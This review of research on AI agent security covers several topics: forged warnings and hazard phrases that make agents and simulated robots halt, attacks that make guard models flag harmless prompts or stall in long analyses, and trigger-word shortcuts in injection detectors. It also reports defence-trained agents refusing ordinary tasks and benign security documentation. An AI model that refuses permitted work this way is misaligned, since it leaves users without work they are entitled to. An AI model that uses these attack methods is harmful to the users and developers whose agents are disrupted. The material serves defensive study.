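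### Believing a false alert

A false alert gives the agent a reason to stop that would be good if it were true. In the experiments with forged compliance holds, Xiao measured how often three agents completed a task normally but failed it once someone had planted a warning. With an ordinary prompt, this happened in 10% of 51 tasks for Gemini 3 Flash, 22% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27% for GPT-5.4. With a prompt to put caution first, the rates rose to 86%, 65% and 41%.

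With the cautious prompt, Gemini went from the most resistant of the three models to the least. It still completed 96% of tasks that contained no warning, so a developer who tested it only on those tasks would have seen nothing wrong. However, the prompt explicitly instructed the agents to stop and report if they found any sign of a hold. Gemini may have followed that instruction more closely than the other two models did, without being persuaded by the warning itself. GPT-5.4's figures are also harder to interpret, because the cautious prompt lowered its success on tasks without a warning from 88% to 71%.

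Xiao also tested whether the agents reacted to the risk or to the style of the warning. Seven documents were under a real litigation hold, so the agent should have stopped. DeepSeek stopped every time when a forceful notice announced the hold, but never when the document only recorded the facts of the court case. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95% of runs with the notice and 48% with the facts alone, and Gemini in 43% and 14%. Only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared in a second set of tasks about publishing documents. The forceful notice also contained an explicit prohibition, so even in this test the agents may have been obeying an order.

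*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separated the effect of believing inserted text from the effect of obeying it. Models were asked to recommend a travel service, such as a diving centre, from a page on which the attacker had written a quarter of the reviews. The planted reviews described an invented hazard at the legitimate businesses and recommended the attacker's business, but gave no instructions. Across four models, this worked for 60% of requests, nearly as often as an explicit injected instruction (66%). Accusing the legitimate businesses of unethical conduct worked for only 8%, about the same as a friendly review that criticised nobody (7%).

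The models therefore seemed to respond to the claimed danger rather than to criticism in general. In most successful attacks, they explicitly ruled out a legitimate business. They still recommended something because the attacker had supplied an alternative. If the false hazard had covered every option, the same reasoning might have left the agent with nothing to recommend, but Zendel and colleagues did not test this.

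Both studies reduced the problem by telling the agent to check claims against other sources. Zendel and colleagues required independent support before the agent rejected a business on safety grounds, and the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 4%. Xiao labelled each source with its level of trust and told the agents to compare warnings with official records. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, the completion rate rose from 27% under the cautious prompt to 100% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 100% for Gemini and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Forging the trust label made little difference as long as the official records were intact.

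The checks have limits. Xiao supplied accurate labels, which a real system would have to obtain. In the publishing tasks, agents told to check still leaked genuinely confidential material in six of 21 cases, compared with nine under the ordinary prompt. The attackers in Zendel and colleagues' test did not adapt to the new rule. An attacker who knew the agent looked for independent support could post the same false hazard from several accounts.

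### Robots that cannot check the alarm

False alerts are harder to check when the agent has no records to consult. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, April 2026) tested them on a simulated home robot controlled by a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, a household task and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had heard. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping. The attacker could only add a phrase of one to five tokens to the transcript, for example by playing it through a hidden speaker.

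The 15 phrases included commands to stop, in English and Chinese, and reports of hazards such as smoke or a spill. Commands caused complete stops more often than hazard reports did. Across all the models, prompts and ways of connecting the microphone, the strongest command stopped the robot in 34% of trials, while the hazard reports stopped it in 2 to 11%. The most effective hazard report concerned an overheating motor, which the robot could not check with its camera. A report of a spilled liquid, which would normally be visible, had little effect.

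Commands worked better, which suggests that many of these stops reflected obedience more than belief in a danger. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL whose safety training had been removed by editing its weights. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original, so at least in this model, the effect seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

The paper tests three ways of connecting the microphone. When the operator's speech and background sounds shared one transcript, the four models stopped in 7 to 12% of trials. When software labelled each speaker as verified or unknown, they stopped in 5 to 14%, so the labels did not reliably help. When the operator typed instructions through a separate channel, they stopped in only 2 to 4%. The reason for this drop is unclear, because the paper describes the attack phrase in that setting as background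 audio in one place and as part of the operator's text in another.

They also compared seven system prompts, which they call defences, although one is an ordinary prompt with no protection. The table shows results for the five most effective phrases. The first number in each cell is the percentage of trials in which the robot stopped completely. The second also includes trials in which it alerted a person or acknowledged the message instead of advancing its task.

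| Prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71 / 77 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 | 84 / 96 |
| Accept only the registered voice | 39 / 44 | 41 / 75 | 57 / 59 | 94 / 100 |
| Check the alert against the camera | 13 / 31 | 10 / 11 | 71 / 71 | 28 / 86 |
| Slow down and ask instead of stopping | 12 / 53 | 8 / 25 | 32 / 34 | 45 / 100 |
| Reason through four checks | 12 / 21 | 14 / 14 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 100 |
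| Distrust all audio | 5 / 5 | 2 / 27 | 30 / 34 | 10 / 98 |
| Require three signals in five seconds | 0 / 39 | 0 / 5 | 30 / 32 | 6 / 87 |

No prompt worked well on every model. The camera check helped three of them but made InternVL stop more often. The prompt about the registered voice failed partly because the model reads a transcript and cannot recognise a voice. Some prompts mainly changed what the robot did instead of its task. Qwen rarely stopped when told to distrust all audio, but it acknowledged 88% of the attack phrases.

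The broader measure probably exaggerates the harm. A robot that notes a message and then carries on has lost one step, and a robot that tells someone about a reported gas leak may be doing the right thing. Qwen also often acknowledged messages when there was no attack. After subtracting that background rate, only 31.5 of the 98 percentage points under the distrust prompt were due to the attack phrases.

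That prompt was also dangerous, because with it all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%. These low rates are unsurprising, since the prompt told the robot not to act on any safety signal from its microphone. Steinberg and Gal conclude that every prompt that reduced false stops also reduced the response to real hazards, because a true alarm and a false one can consist of the same words. Xiao's agents could avoid much of this trade-off by looking up a document's official status, but the robot could not check its motor's temperature because it had no sensor reading for it.

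Adding a different alert phrase was more effective than repeating the same one. A single strong phrase played once stopped Qwen in 70% of trials. Playing it twice lowered the rate to 46%, but playing two different phrases raised it to 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-5 Nano were 65%, 69% and 97%. In their written reasoning, the models often treated different phrases as separate evidence of the same emergency. But the phrases all came from one attacker, so they did not corroborate each other as independent warnings would. A saboteur might similarly post several differently worded warnings on the online shop's issue tracker, though nobody has tested this on coding agents.

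The effect continued in four-turn conversations, in which each model could read its own earlier answers. Without protection, Qwen stopped on 87% of the turns that contained an attack phrase, compared with 28% of isolated decisions. Steinberg and Gal infer from this that earlier talk of danger makes the model more likely to stop. But the conversation may have added much less than this difference, because the 28% appears to include weak phrases. With the five strongest phrases, Qwen stopped at 84% of isolated decisions.

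All of this took place in simulation, and the defences tested were all changes to the prompt. Steinberg and Gal also suggest, but did not test, verifying the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model or leaving emergency stops to a separate safety system.

### How benchmarks score a stop

Suppose the bug report orders the agent to send away the shop's customer list, and the agent recognises the attack and ends the session. The data is safe but the repair is unfinished. Whether this counts as a success depends on the measure. Debenedetti and colleagues use three:

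- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share that it completes correctly when there is an attack, without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An agent that stops at the first sign of trouble gets a perfect score on targeted attack success, because the attacker never gets the list. The unfinished repair counts only against its utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that ended the task whenever it suspected an injection. On GPT-4o, it cut targeted attack success from about 48% to 8%, but utility under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%. Although the detector is a separate classifier, an agent that abandoned tasks just as readily would lose utility in the same way.

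An agent can have low utility under attack without refusing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaces information the agent needs. If it overwrites the bill that the user wants to pay, even a perfect agent cannot finish the task. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) got agents to repeat actions or take irrelevant ones until they failed, with failure rates above 80% in several settings. A score based only on completed tasks would not distinguish these failures from refusals.

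Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusing is not a safe default for an agent, because it leaves the user stranded. They propose scoring each action *a* on three separate questions:

- Competence, C(*a*), is 1 if the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint, R(*a*), is 1 if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that the authority the action uses lies within the authority *A* that the user granted.
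- Resistance, B(*a*), is 1 if the action does not obey an attacker.

An action is fully acceptable only if all three scores equal 1. The agent that protects the customer list and quits scores 0 for competence and 1 for the other two. An agent that quits because of an instruction in the bug report scores 0 for both competence and resistance. A single refusal score would not distinguish these two cases. A false alert is harder to classify because it is unclear from the definitions whether an agent that acts on a planted lie is obeying the attacker.

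A benchmark also has to reward agents for stopping when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the agent should act in one task of each pair and hold back in the other. In 37% of the pairs, the reason for holding back emerges only once the agent starts using its tools. The two kinds of task are scored separately, but the main measure is accuracy on the pairs, so an agent cannot do well by always stopping. However, all of the benchmark's reasons for stopping are genuine. An agent could score well and still fall for a forged hold, so Xiao added false warnings to the tasks in which the agent should act.

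## How easily can a guard model be made to flag harmless work?

An agent that ignores every planted warning can still fail its task if a guard model stops it. Developers place a guard model around another model to label text as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's real-time classifiers do this, but outsiders cannot examine them, so most published tests use guards that anyone can download. Some of these, such as Meta's Llama Guard series, check for harmful content, while others, called injection detectors, check for text written to take control of the model.

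### Jailbreaking in reverse

Zhang and colleagues began research on the reverse of a jailbreak in a 2024 study. They searched for short, innocent-looking text that would make a guard model reject harmless requests. They assumed an attacker could insert this text into the template that a user's software wraps around every request, for example by exploiting a security flaw. In the main experiments, the attacker also had a complete copy of the guard model.

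The search began with an openly harmful request. Adding it to harmless prompts already made the guard flag many of them. A program then replaced and deleted words, keeping versions that were shorter and further from the original meaning but still made the guard flag prompts. The search therefore served mainly to make the text harder for a person to notice. On average, a 30-character text using only English words caused Llama Guard 3 to flag 97% of harmless prompts, which included general questions, programming exercises and maths problems.

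The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each guard flagged. The inserted texts averaged between 35 and 77 characters.

| Guard | Text at the end of the prompt | Text at a random point | Random point, with a list of toxic words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 84% | 82% |

The newest version was the easiest to set off in every column. The random positions are closest to the case of a bug report, because whoever files it cannot choose where it will land in the agent's context. But the prompts in these tests were only about 100 to 3,000 characters long, and the attack worked less well on longer ones. An agent's context can be more than a hundred times longer, so a short string in the middle of it may have much less effect.

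An attacker without a copy of the safeguard can try many texts and see which ones the safeguard rejects. This method made Llama Guard 3 block 51 to 87% of prompts, depending on where the text was placed, but GPT-4o blocked only 12 to 16%. Texts tuned on Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 block 66% of prompts and the original Llama Guard block 28%, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protects it. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o was answering the prompts, whereas the guards were only labelling them.

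The paper also tests two defences from jailbreak research. One randomly changes the text before the guard reads it, and the other adds a protective prompt tuned to counteract attacks. Both made the attack less effective, but the guard then caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack. The paper's remaining advice is ordinary software security and a manual check of the prompt template if many requests suddenly fail.

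### Altered photographs

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) later extended the attack to images in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They made small changes to the pixels of ordinary photographs so that guards that read both images and text would flag them. An attacker could post the photographs publicly and wait for people to use them in requests. The attacker cannot know what those people will ask, so the researchers tuned each photograph to look to the guard like a whole collection of unsafe images.

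They then paired the photographs with realistic requests that they had not used in the tuning. On one set of photographs, the four guards flagged 76 to 86% of these pairs. An attacker could also choose which category of harm the guard reported. When the researchers aimed for "violent crimes", Llama Guard 3 Vision gave that label to 81% of the photographs. Compressing, smoothing or blurring the images reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to between 61 and 71%.

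This attack also required a copy of the guard, and photographs tuned for one guard triggered the others less than 4% of the time. In the online shop repair, the attacker could include an altered screenshot in the bug report, but would have to know which guard the developer used and be able to download it.

The guards flagged at most 0.4% of unaltered photographs, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) attributes this low rate to the test's design. Shi and colleagues used only photographs that a guard had already passed as safe, and they replaced any request that caused a false positive on a clean image. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the guards rarely make mistakes without an attacker.

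### Trigger words as shortcuts

Guards also flag harmless text that nobody has tuned to trigger them. In training, a guard learns whatever features separate the attacks from the harmless examples. If the word "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare in the harmless examples, the guard can score well just by reacting to that word.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure how easily guard models flag harmless prompts. They compared how often words appeared in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise review the words that stood out. The language model wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of these trigger words, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand.

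An injection detector should pass all 339 prompts, but four openly available detectors each flagged more than 40% of them. One of them, ProtectAIv2, mistook a question about ignoring a warning in some code for an attack. Li and Liu examined how much weight it gave each word and found that "ignore" dominated.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing a single word, because harmless prompts with trigger words may also differ from other harmless prompts in other ways. Inserting a trigger word such as "override" into a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, while inserting a random technical term of similar length had no such effect. The study covered both separate guards and models trained to resist injections.

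A harmless bug report could easily contain several trigger words. It might tell the reader to ignore a warning, override a setting and run a command with "sudo", which gives the command administrator rights. A detector that relies on these words could block the report from reaching the agent.

### Whether retraining removes the shortcut

Li and Liu also proposed a remedy. After training a detector, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a shortcut. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless examples containing the flagged tokens, then retrained the detector with these examples. The retrained detector, also called InjecGuard, classified 87% of NotInject correctly.

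InjecGuard did much worse in a test the following year. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) placed NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests to assistants for six subjects, such as travel, shopping and Python programming, and hid real attacks in similar requests. The table shows the results for five detectors and two general language models prompted to act as detectors.

| Detector | Harmless Python requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged, other five subjects | Attacks missed, all six subjects |
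|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 27% | 43–82% | 15–31% |
| InjecGuard | 1% | 98–100% | 36–100% |
| PromptGuard | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Deepset | 100% | 17–83% | 0–1% |
| Fmops | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 3–13% | 7–16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 20–30% | 58–76% |

Some of these results are hard to believe. In five subjects, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of harmless requests and missed at least 98% of attacks. Reversing its answers would make it almost perfect in those subjects, so the test may contain a mistake, such as swapped labels. Fmops flagged nothing here, but it had flagged more than 40% of NotInject. The other rows are more plausible and show that a detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between subjects. GPT-4o had the best balance of errors, but it also wrote the test prompts, which may have given it an advantage.

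Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own detectors for three of the subjects, using prompts they had generated the same way as the test prompts. These detectors flagged at most 2% of harmless requests and missed almost no attacks. But on NotInject they got only 79% right, fewer than InjecGuard. Each team's detector did best on the kind of text that team had generated.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on artificial harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This almost eliminated false positives on other artificial prompts, but the detectors still wrongly flagged many real prompts about security-related subjects from public collections. Training on more artificial prompts did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on real prompts would.

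Ordinary test scores can hide these errors. Researchers often rate a detector by its F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged texts that are attacks and R is the share of attacks that the detector flags. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on the usual kind of test but flagged about a third of the real security-related prompts. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves could reach an F1 score of 0.95 at any threshold while flagging at most 10% of those prompts.

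The researchers chose subjects likely to cause trouble, so the figure of a third is not an estimate of how often a detector would make mistakes in normal use. But some agents read a lot of text on such subjects. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) raises the same concern about email detectors, which may seem strong when tested only on attacks and ordinary messages but still block realistic harmless ones.

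### Guards that react to more trigger words

NotInject is still in use. In a comparison from September 2026, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran it on eight guards and counted the false positives separately for prompts with one, two and three trigger words:

| Guard | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
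| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates are far lower than those of the detectors in 2024, but this does not show that injection detectors have improved. These guards mostly look for harmful content, so a word like "ignore" should affect them less, and Llama Guard 3 already did well on NotInject in 2024. Each column also covers only 113 prompts, so 0.9% is a single prompt. Only Granite Guardian's increase, from two prompts to twelve, is large.

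Most guards read a text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", which makes it easy for them to rely on a few striking words. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Its score is s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe), and it flags the text if s is above zero. Since the whole text contributes to the score, one alarming word should have less influence.

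A guard with a perfect result on NotInject can still flag harmless requests. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. A guard can also get a perfect result by flagging very little. At the standard threshold, two of the three versions of ShieldGemma had by far the lowest average scores for detecting harmful content.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to agents, Lek and colleagues asked the guards to judge answers in 250 pairs, where the same harmless answer followed a safe prompt in one case and an unsafe prompt in the other. The unsafe prompts raised the share of answers labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers.

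In the online shop repair, this kind of error could block a harmless fix to the order system because attack code from the bug report was also in the context. OpenAI's second-stage check also judges the response, but these results show that a guard judging the response can still be influenced by the prompt.

### Trapping a guard in its own analysis

Some guards write an analysis before giving a verdict on each of the agent's actions. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so an attacker can delay the agent by making the analysis longer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Shield to Target* with text in the web pages, files and messages that an agent reads.

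The planted text resembles the outline that a guard follows in its own analysis, but requires far more detail. The guard keeps filling in the outline as part of its analysis, sometimes repeating itself until it reaches a length limit. Earlier attacks on reasoning models used distractions such as difficult puzzles. These made a guard write at most 1.2 times as much as usual, probably because it inspected the puzzle without trying to solve it.

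Zhou and colleagues tuned their text on one open guard and tested it on eight models acting as guards, including that one. The models wrote 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. Unlike the strings tuned against Llama Guard, this text is fluent, and it worked on models from several companies, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It also got past ProtectAIv2, the detector that had reacted to the word "ignore", which gave it a less than 0.1% probability of being an injection.

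The researchers then attacked complete agent systems. The largest delay occurred in a system where a guard checked the messages between several cooperating agents. One check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times longer than normal. The average delay for attacks through the same channel was eightfold. When several agents shared one guard, agents that had read nothing suspicious had to wait about two minutes for a check on another agent to finish.

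The test on a coding agent is closest to the online shop repair. The researchers used OpenHands, an open-source agent that rates the risk of each of its own actions, so the same model did the work and the safety check. They planted text in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The agent then used 26 times as many reasoning tokens on average. The researchers estimate this would raise the time spent on safety checks in a typical task from about two minutes to an hour. The study covered 20 tasks, but the average for the README seems to come from only three.

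The planted text also caused false positives. The agent rated some legitimate actions as medium or high risk when the text was present, though it never rated an action as high risk without it. Such ratings could lead a program to block those actions, so a single piece of text can both delay an agent and make its guard stop the work.

If the guard reaches a time limit set by the developer without giving a verdict, the program must either halt the action or let it proceed unchecked. In a test with ten shopping tasks, a web agent completed five without an attack. Under attack, it completed three when a timeout halted the action and six when a timeout let the action through. The actions let through included a payment that the guard had not reviewed. With only ten tasks, the rise from five to six could be due to chance.

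A guard that normally writes very little is harder to trap into writing at length. ShieldAgent, a guard for agents that operate a whole desktop, normally writes about 170 tokens per check. Zhou and colleagues made it write 18 times as much, but only by forcing it to continue past the point where it would have stopped, which someone who controls only a web page or a bug report could not do.

They also warn that more capable guards may get stuck for longer because they follow the planted outline more closely. Their evidence is mixed. In the web test, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini 28-fold but DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, only 7-fold.

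### From open guards to private classifiers

Providers also train their classifiers on examples, so those classifiers could learn similar shortcuts. Anthropic's training data includes harmless text, which should help. But in Shire and Kim's tests, harmless examples helped mainly with text similar to those examples, and an agent's context will contain text that the classifier's developers did not anticipate.

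Success rates on open guards, such as the 97% on Llama Guard 3, do not predict the rates for Claude or GPT-6. An attacker cannot download a provider's classifier and tune text against its internal workings. Tuning by trial and error would take many requests, which the provider could notice. Text tuned against one guard also transferred poorly to guards with different designs.

The weak transfer is not very reassuring either. Zhang and colleagues tuned their texts to be short and look innocent, but someone who posts on a public issue tracker may need neither quality. A person would notice a long passage of real attack code, but an agent may open the issue first. Providers build their classifiers to detect such code, so the attacker might not need to tune anything. The tests on open guards do not measure how often such a passage would stop an agent doing harmless work.

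The long-analysis attack depends even more on the design of the classifier. Zhou and colleagues used Claude and GPT models as guards by giving them instructions from published guard systems, but did not test Anthropic's or OpenAI's own classifiers. Anthropic's linear probe computes a score without generating text, so planted text cannot prolong its analysis. OpenAI's second stage is a model trained to reason about safety, so it is more like the guards that the attack slowed down, but its vulnerability would depend on how long OpenAI lets it reason.

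## Does training against prompt injection make agents refuse more?

A guard model can learn shortcuts when the attacks in its training data look alike. So can the agent itself, because developers also train agents on examples of injected text. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found that some models trained this way refused ordinary tasks before they had read anything suspicious. Other training methods barely reduce an agent's performance, and much of the difference seems to come from the training examples.

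### How defence training works

One influential method comes from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*. Each training example has an input and two possible answers. In a typical input, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe and the rejected answer is about yoga. Training minimises this loss:

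L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

Here x is the input, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the answer about yoga less likely, compared with the original model.

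Chen and colleagues train the model with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and neither is a refusal. They explicitly exclude defences that detect an attack and then decline to respond, because they want the model to complete the user's task even under attack. An earlier method, StruQ, also trains the model to give the preferred answer but does not show it a rejected one.

### What the model may learn instead

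SecAlign's training data always had the injected instruction at the end. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that models trained on this data learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. The last instruction in an agent's first prompt is often the user's request, since it follows the standing instructions. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty answer. SecAlign training cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that a large Llama model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%.

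The researchers made two changes. They put about half of the injections at the start of the data, and they trained on the original model's own answers instead of answers from an outdated model. With both changes, the Llama model completed 84.5% of tasks, up from 59.8% originally. With either change alone, it completed only 15.5%. The improvement was specific to this model, which had often repeated tool calls or failed to produce a usable one. Three other models lost one or two percentage points.

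The position of text in a prompt can also cause explicit refusals. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. In a test of general knowledge, Llama-3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones after StruQ training, while the original model refused no more than 4% of either. The second question was in the position where the training data had put the attacks.

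Training against prompt injection can make a model refuse more if refusing is enough to pass the training tasks. In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to prioritise instructions from the system, then the developer, then the user, and last those in tool results. Some training tasks involved protecting a password, and a model can pass those by refusing whenever a password appears. The researchers therefore added tasks in which the password was not secret and a refusal counted as a failure. Without these added tasks, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83 and its helpfulness score from 0.77 to 0.61, while its score for resisting attacks rose only from 0.94 to 0.96.

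### The autonomy tax study

Li and Zhao tested small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They compared the original models with versions trained with StruQ and SecAlign, and also tested a Meta-SecAlign model released by Meta. The tasks contained no real attacks, but each tool result had a 30% chance of having an attack-like phrase added to it. An agent that had not finished after ten steps timed out.

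| Model | Defence training | Failed at first step | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

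The StruQ and SecAlign versions failed at the first step on roughly 47 to 77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for the original models. The agents had not yet received any tool results, so the added phrases cannot have caused these failures. The SecAlign models refused to use their tools, while the StruQ models mostly wrote tool calls that the program could not read. The StruQ failures are more a loss of skill than an increase in caution.

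SecAlign raised timeouts from 13% to 36% for Llama-3 and from 50% to 99% for Mistral. The paper's summary gives the rise as 13% to 99%, which combines Llama-3's figure before SecAlign with Mistral's figure after it.

Li and Zhao also tested 61 harmless passages of technical documentation. The original models refused none of them, while the StruQ and SecAlign versions refused between 25% and 71%. The SecAlign version of Llama-3 refused only 1 of 30 general passages but 14 of 31 about security. For example, it would help override a timeout setting but would not help bypass a certificate check on a developer's test system. An agent like this might refuse to work on an honest bug report about a login flaw.

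However, the researchers chose passages that an original model had accepted and a defended one had refused. The rates therefore indicate what kind of text can cause a refusal, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary work. Meta-SecAlign refused 0.2% of harmless prompts, apparently in a larger set that the researchers had not selected this way.

### How one refusal becomes a failed task

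In one of Li and Zhao's examples, a user asks for the quarterly report in a documents folder. The original Llama-3 lists the folder's contents at step 1 and names the report at step 2. The SecAlign version replies at step 1 that it cannot access files, although its instructions list the tools for doing so. The program finds no tool call and treats this as an error the model can correct, so it adds a message asking for another approach and calls the model again. The model's input now includes its own refusal along with the same task, and it refuses again. This repeats until the task times out at step 10.

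Retrying helps if failures are random, but something about particular tasks must have kept making the SecAlign version fail. It timed out on 36% of tasks, whereas an independent 47% chance of refusing at each step would produce ten refusals in a row on only about 0.05% of tasks. Li and Zhao also had the models always choose the most likely next token, which removed the variation that might have made a retry succeed.

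The StruQ version of Llama-3 started properly on only 23% of tasks but completed 80%, so retries must have rescued it from a bad start on more than half of all tasks. Mistral with SecAlign started properly on 54% of tasks but completed only one task. In one of its failures, the agent was supposed to check a bank balance and transfer money if there was enough. It checked the balance correctly, then took no action for the remaining nine steps. Refusals at the first step therefore explain only some of the timeouts.

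The Codex program described earlier doesn't retry. It treats a message without a tool call as the end of the turn, so a single refusal during the online shop repair would return the unfinished job to the developer.

### Reasons to doubt the general claim

Li and Zhao conclude that current defence training makes agents fundamentally unreliable, but their version of SecAlign may have refused so often because its training rewarded refusals. In their sample from the training data, the user asks for the contents of a file that also contains a malicious order. The preferred answer says that the model cannot follow instructions from the file and that the file looks hostile, but it never gives the contents. In the original SecAlign, the preferred answer completes the user's task. This explanation depends on the sample being typical of Li and Zhao's training data.

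The Meta-SecAlign result also counts against the general claim. The model's task completion rate was only one percentage point lower than that of the undefended Llama-3, although the proper comparison would be with Llama-3.1, since Meta based the model on it. When Li and Zhao labelled tool results as untrusted, as Meta intended, the model completed 89.7% of tasks and never refused. Meta trained it to complete the user's task, but Li and Zhao treat the absence of any warning or refusal as a failure of the defence.

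The completion rates may be too high. In every row of the table, completed and timed-out tasks add up to 100%, which would mean that no agent finished with a wrong answer. That is implausible for such small models, since a Llama model almost nine times as large completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks in Meta's tests. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing correctly, but they seem to have counted every task that the agent declared finished.

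### Results from larger models

Two later studies trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, begin with an ideal, which is that the model should respond to an attacked input exactly as the original model would respond to the same input without the attack:

π(·|x with injection) = π₀(·|x without injection)

SecPO's loss compares the new model's behaviour on an attacked input with the original model's behaviour on the clean version. The researchers can make this comparison because they insert the attacks themselves and still have the clean inputs. SecAlign's loss instead uses the original model's behaviour on the attacked input. Since the original often obeys attacks, this makes it harder for the new model to learn to resist them. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks, which another model improved over up to 240 attempts each.

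*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same ideal by scoring each token of an answer separately. The paper compares this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives one score to the whole answer. If an answer completes the user's task and then also obeys the attacker, a single score cannot show which part was wrong.

| Study | Defence training | Tasks completed without an attack | Success rate of a standard attack |
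|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None | 89.7% | 26.9% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 2.2% |
| | SecPO | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | None | 92.8% | 26.7% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| | GRPO | 82.5% | 0.7% |
| | SecOPD | 90.7% | 4.7% |

In these AgentDojo results, only GRPO substantially lowered task completion, by about ten percentage points, and it also stopped more attacks than the other methods in the same study. SecPO stopped every standard attack without lowering completion. An attacker who could try 800 injections per task succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. That test covered only 80 cases, and the SecPO study switched off the model's private reasoning, which most current agents use.

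Training can have smaller side effects that don't show up in completion rates. Peng and colleagues examined 46 maths problems that the original model had solved and the SecOPD version had not. Only four of the failures were mathematical errors. In 20, the model had switched to an unrelated problem or corrupted its final answer, and in ten it had stopped before giving a complete answer. Even so, the SecOPD version scored slightly higher than the original on the test overall.

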